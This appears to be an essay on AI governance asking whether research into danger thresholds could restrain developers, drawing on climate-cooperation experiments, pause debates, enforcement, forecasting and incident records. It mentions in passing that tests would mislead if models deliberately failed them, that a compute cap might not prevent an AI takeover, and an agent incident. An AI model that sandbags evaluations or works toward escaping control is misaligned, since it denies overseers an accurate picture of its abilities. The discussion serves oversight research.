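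On a dry road, a car needs about 45 metres to brake from 90 km/h and 14 metres from 50. Slowing from 90 to 50 therefore lets a driver who can see 20 metres ahead stop in time, but not one who can see only five. For AI, visibility is how early tests would reveal a danger, and it seems to be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators at METR are finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter most for self-accelerating research.

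Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Research would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead.

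The Trump administration gives the race even more weight. In November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. The White House has also sponsored a voluntary accord, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators inside the company.

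A movable limit is hardly better than a fixed one for people whose priority is the race with China, because either could hold back American companies while Chinese ones continued. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up somewhere between 30% and 80% of that lead if China did not slow down too.

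## What is the case for research into thresholds?

Lawmakers today would have to choose any limit, fixed or movable, without knowing where danger begins. Von Wendt ended *Where are the red lines for AI?* by calling for research to find out. He thought the answer might restrain developers even without a law. Hardly anyone eats unidentified mushrooms from the woods or drinks aquarium cleaner to treat Covid, because people understand that the risk far exceeds the benefit. If developers understood equally well which conditions make an AI an existential threat, they might not build it, at least for some time. Investors would expect huge losses from such an AI, and no one would gain fame from it if it destroyed the world.

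The knowledge would also shift the burden of proof to developers. If a planned system met the known conditions for danger, they would have to show that their containment was fail-safe. Evidence alone wouldn't be enough, because a regulator, an insurer or a board would have to demand that proof.

Von Wendt's point about investors is strongest if disaster is nearly certain. Suppose a company could gain $500 billion from a risky system and can lose no more than its own value of $1,000 billion, however much harm it does to everyone else. Building the system then has a positive expected return for the company as long as the chance of disaster is below one in three. Owners who would die in the disaster have more reason to stop, but this will influence them only if they believe the disaster could happen.

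Some developers say they would stop if they came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it can be, but Lifland quotes him as adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise gives little assurance until someone settles what evidence would change his mind.

### Paying to avoid a disaster

The best evidence that a known danger point changes behaviour comes from experiments on climate cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips and €20 that could not buy chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players announced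 non-binding targets and pledges before they bought anything.

An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought their shares, the tenth would save about €5 by refusing but lose €15. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this kind of situation as one in which nature herself enforces the agreement.

Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss avoided the disaster. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Sixteen of these bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. Groups that knew the threshold bought more than 150 chips on average, and the others bought fewer than 80.

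Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how much players knew about the threshold, testing ten groups at each range of uncertainty.

| Threshold | Value to a player of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 | 98% |
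| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 | 18% |

The second column explains the collapse. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, and the group's total is already within that range, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1/R. This makes a chip worth 0.05 + 15/R euros to the player who buys it, which exceeds the chip's €1 price only if R is below about 15.8. For the widest range, a chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the whole group, so each player does better by leaving the purchase to someone else.

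The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably share those groups and are not fully independent.

### From students to AI developers

Companies and states would often learn where the danger lies only after they had begun to compete. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of late knowledge in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups were given a wide range in which the threshold could lie, and the experimenters unexpectedly narrowed it halfway through. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and groups that knew only the wide range throughout had a 42% chance. Narrowing the range to within 10% of the middle value raised the chance to 61%, while narrowing it to within 30% left it at 38%.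 Late knowledge therefore seems to help if it is precise, although the improvement to 61% was not statistically significant. Those groups did contribute significantly more in the later rounds.

AI researchers are nowhere near that precision. Estimates of how quickly training becomes cheaper range from twofold to 50-fold a year, and there is no agreed scale for measuring danger. Even for the climate, which scientists understand much better, Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall to near zero, and that this could never happen.

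Higher stakes might compensate for some of this. In the formula, the widest range that still allows cooperation grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, it would be about 158 chips, wider than any range in the experiments. If developers expected to lose everything, even a rough idea of the danger point might restrain them. No one has tested this with losses on that scale, and the argument assumes that players believe in the loss. The students had no reason to doubt the experimenters, whereas AI companies dispute the danger.

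Cooperation on AI is also harder than in the game in one respect. The students had to reach a total together, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little, whereas a single AI company could cause the disaster alone. If ten companies each independently have a 90% chance of judging correctly that a system is too dangerous to build, the chance that all ten do so is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). But states can inspect and punish each other, which the students could not do. The experiments therefore suggest that better knowledge would help, though their success rates are weak evidence of how often AI companies would hold back.

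### Will someone cross the line anyway?

A commenter on von Wendt's post asked how long it would take "for some idiot to do it anyway". The game gives this worry some support. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold and the loss, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

The same commenter partly answered this by pointing out that far fewer people have access to large amounts of computing power than to aquarium cleaner. That protection fades as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI's best guess is that a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $100,000 in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Shared understanding could give people more time, and von Wendt claimed only that. Another commenter wanted red lines to have a wide safety margin, partly because some people would try to cross them.

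### Is enforcement the real obstacle?

Critics can fairly say that governments and companies already know enough to worry but lack a way to hold one another to a limit. Barrett and Dannenberg reached a similar conclusion about the climate. They recommend treaties that change what countries gain by cooperating, because scientists can't locate the climate threshold precisely. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by letting others do the work, it will want to join as long as others join too.

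A legal penalty can also create a sharp line where there is no natural one. Companies can know exactly what would trigger a fine or the loss of chips, even though they may not know where catastrophe begins. Research would still matter, because someone has to decide where to set the line.

Enforcement can begin before that research is finished. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on compute for improving AI, which doesn't depend on knowing where danger begins. They think the cap might gain a year, which would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. A lasting agreement would have to specify which systems people may build, so the delay would also be a good time to study thresholds.

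Experts who met to discuss enforceable red lines found both problems unsolved. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law, in London on 4 December 2025. There, 76 experts from 16 countries looked for measurable, enforceable thresholds. They proposed red lines and institutions but produced no measurements. Many warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. The experts also suggested automatic restrictions at certain levels of capability, but left those levels "yet to be defined". They expected any limit on self-improvement to seem arbitrary, because AI already helps to improve AI and does so by degrees.

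### False assurance and help for rivals

A published threshold can make every model below it look safe. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a very large increase in capability. A model ten points below the threshold may therefore be much closer to being dangerous than it seems.

Developers may also treat the number as a target. The students who knew the threshold bought 150.9 chips on average, almost exactly what they needed, and chip makers designed products just under American export limits.

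Researchers can reduce both problems by publishing a range instead of a single number. Suppose danger is equally likely to begin anywhere between 60 and 100 on some scale. A limit of 80 has a 50% chance of being too high, while a limit of 65 has a 12.5% chance. Lawmakers could then choose the lower limit and assume that companies will build right up to it. An honest range may be wide, though, and wide ranges destroyed cooperation in the experiments, which is another reason to attach a definite penalty to the limit.

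Measurements might also help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a study identified which feature made models more dangerous, rivals could use the finding to make their own models more capable. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, "responding in kind", so one company's disclosure can encourage another's. For more sensitive results, outside evaluators could see the data and publish only their conclusions, although readers would have to trust them.

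### Training models that differ in one feature

Because size and breadth have grown together in existing models, researchers would have to train new ones to separate their effects. They might choose three sizes (100 million, one billion and ten billion parameters) and train each on text from two, six or 18 domains. Repeating every combination three times, to see how much results vary by chance, would take 27 models. If each model reads 20 billion tokens, the total is

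9 × 6 × (0.1 + 1 + 10) × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

This would take about 27,000 chip-hours on A100s running at 40% of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost roughly $53,000, probably less than salaries. Even the largest run would stay below 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require approval.

It is hard to vary the number of domains a model is trained on while keeping everything else constant. With 20 billion tokens in total, a model trained on two domains gets 10 billion tokens about each, while one trained on 18 gets about 1.1 billion, so the broader model is also shallower. Researchers could train a second set of models with the same amount of text per domain, but then the total would vary. They would need to compare both sets.

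Small models can sometimes predict the results of larger ones. Arkil Patel reports using models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. The method worked about as well as testing small models directly on the benchmarks and used about 10,000 times less compute.

That result concerns ordinary benchmarks. Researchers could use a family of small models to test whether broader training makes mistakes less predictable, or whether size changes that effect. They could not use it to find where the ability to build a weapon begins, because none of the models would have that ability. At the same prices, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $450 million and a set of 27 about $12 billion, so repeating the experiment at the frontier is not realistic.

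### Writing the threshold down first

Researchers who look at results before choosing a threshold can nearly always find one that fits. They could instead use a new model's compute, loss or general capability to predict its abilities before anyone tests it, and score the predictions afterwards.

Companies do part of this when they set capability thresholds in advance, as a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes. But they seldom commit to a prediction that a dangerous capability will appear when some simpler measure reaches a particular value.

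*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of making this kind of prediction. Some methods predict an agent's benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first estimate a measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. The researchers judged the methods by backtesting, which means using older data to forecast results that are already known. Forecasting the results of future models would be a stricter test, because nobody could adjust a method to fit results that don't exist yet.

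A standard way to score a forecast is

(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher who gives a 90% chance that a model will pass a hacking test scores 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a proposed threshold is useful only if it leads to an average score below 0.25.

The Athens participants suggested that developers make tamper-proof commitments about their systems' capabilities before release, so that nobody could quietly revise them later. Evaluators could commit to a threshold in the same way, by publishing a digital fingerprint of the document and revealing the text only after the test, so that developers would have no number to aim for beforehand.

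Such studies would need little computing beyond the tests. They could show that a feature predicts an ability, but not how often people would use that ability to do harm. The results would also be misleading if models deliberately failed the tests, and a relationship that held for past designs might not hold for a new one.

### One test text for every laboratory

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, but outsiders can't compare its values with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz wants every leading laboratory to publish its figures, ideally in comparable form, but would accept separate scales at first.

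A shared test would need very little compute. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations per token, so a text of 2.5 million tokens takes 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 11 hours on one A100 at 40% of its top speed. A text of that length should also be enough to distinguish a loss of 0.68 from one of 0.70. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are independent, the average has a standard error of 2/√2,500,000, or about 0.0013. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but it should still be small enough to tell the two losses apart.

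The main obstacle is the lack of access to the companies' unreleased models. Pachocki and Kaplan both say they want shared measures, so they could start by giving access to older models that no longer have much commercial value.

The results would show whether the same abilities appear at the same loss in different companies' models. If so, the window of 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki is watching would reflect more than a pattern in OpenAI's own code. Otherwise, a common limit on loss would be hard to defend. The test could not measure what models gain from later training.

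### Matching incidents to features

The Future Society argues that incident records can help people refine existing red lines and see where new ones are needed. In November 2025 it helped run a workshop on AI incidents with experts from the OECD's network. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who will report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI leads.

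To learn about thresholds, researchers would need to record the same features, such as capability score, autonomy, access and monitorability, for systems involved in incidents and for similar systems without incidents. Suppose 30 of 40 systems involved in incidents had unrestricted internet access, compared with 40 of 160 similar systems without incidents. The odds of having such access would be 30 to 10 in the first group and 40 to 120 in the second, or nine times as high in the first.

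A link between internet access and incidents would be a reason to look closely at internet access, but companies may give more access to their most capable models, and capability could be the real cause of the incidents. Companies that monitor their systems carefully will also report more incidents. Collecting the records would take years of cooperation from companies that have reasons to keep them private. Most records would describe minor failures, and researchers would have to assume that the features behind those failures also matter in a catastrophe.
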